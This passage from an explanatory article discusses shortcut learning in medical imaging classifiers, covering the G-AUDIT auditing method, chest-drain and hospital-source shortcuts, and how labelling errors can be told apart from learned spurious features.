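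To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with about the same utility as a real attribute, trained a classifier, and reversed the mark's link with the label in the test images. AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case for a perfectly visible mark and does not measure harm from any classifier in use. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the method with hundreds of trained models, and the method reliably identified artefacts almost invisible to people.

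The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes a real failure of this kind, in which a skin-cancer classifier produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin.

G-AUDIT can assess only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues say G-AUDIT would find shortcuts such as chest drains automatically, but ChestX-ray14 had no record of drains until people marked them. An expert must also decide whether an attribute is legitimate evidence, as a patient's age may be for cancer.

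### How common the failure is, and what causes it

We cannot estimate from these cases how often classifiers learn the wrong similarity. Undetected errors never reach the literature, and researchers who look for a shortcut and find none have less reason to publish. None of these studies covered a random sample of the classifiers that hospitals or websites use.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset can pass these tests for sharpness and contrast and still contain other shortcuts. The positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish data came from BIMCV, one of the three curated datasets.

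It is also hard to tell whether the teacher's labels or the student's similarity caused an error. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some ChestX-ray14 images have positive labels although they were taken after treatment. If the air has gone and the drain remains, a student that relies on drains will match the teacher's labels more often than one that relies on air, so the wrong labels would encourage the wrong similarity. Correcting the labels would probably not remove the shortcut, because many real pneumothoraces also appear with drains.

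In Zech and colleagues' data, the teacher helped create the link between hospital and disease. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, which raised the hospital's recorded rate. The patients differed too, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines used for people too ill to move.

Poor labels can also lower accuracy without any shortcut. Of the bone and joint X-ray cases in which a radiologist found degenerative joint disease, the original labels marked only 60% as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. A classifier trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.91 overall. The disease is also subtle on an X-ray, so the labels may not be the only cause of the lower AUC.

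An experimenter could separate the causes by training the same network on the same images with corrected labels. For pneumothorax, SIIM-ACR is a suitable starting point because a radiologist has outlined every pneumothorax in it. If a network trained on those labels still did worse on patients without drains, after allowing for how visible each pneumothorax is, the software's labelling errors could not fully explain the difference.
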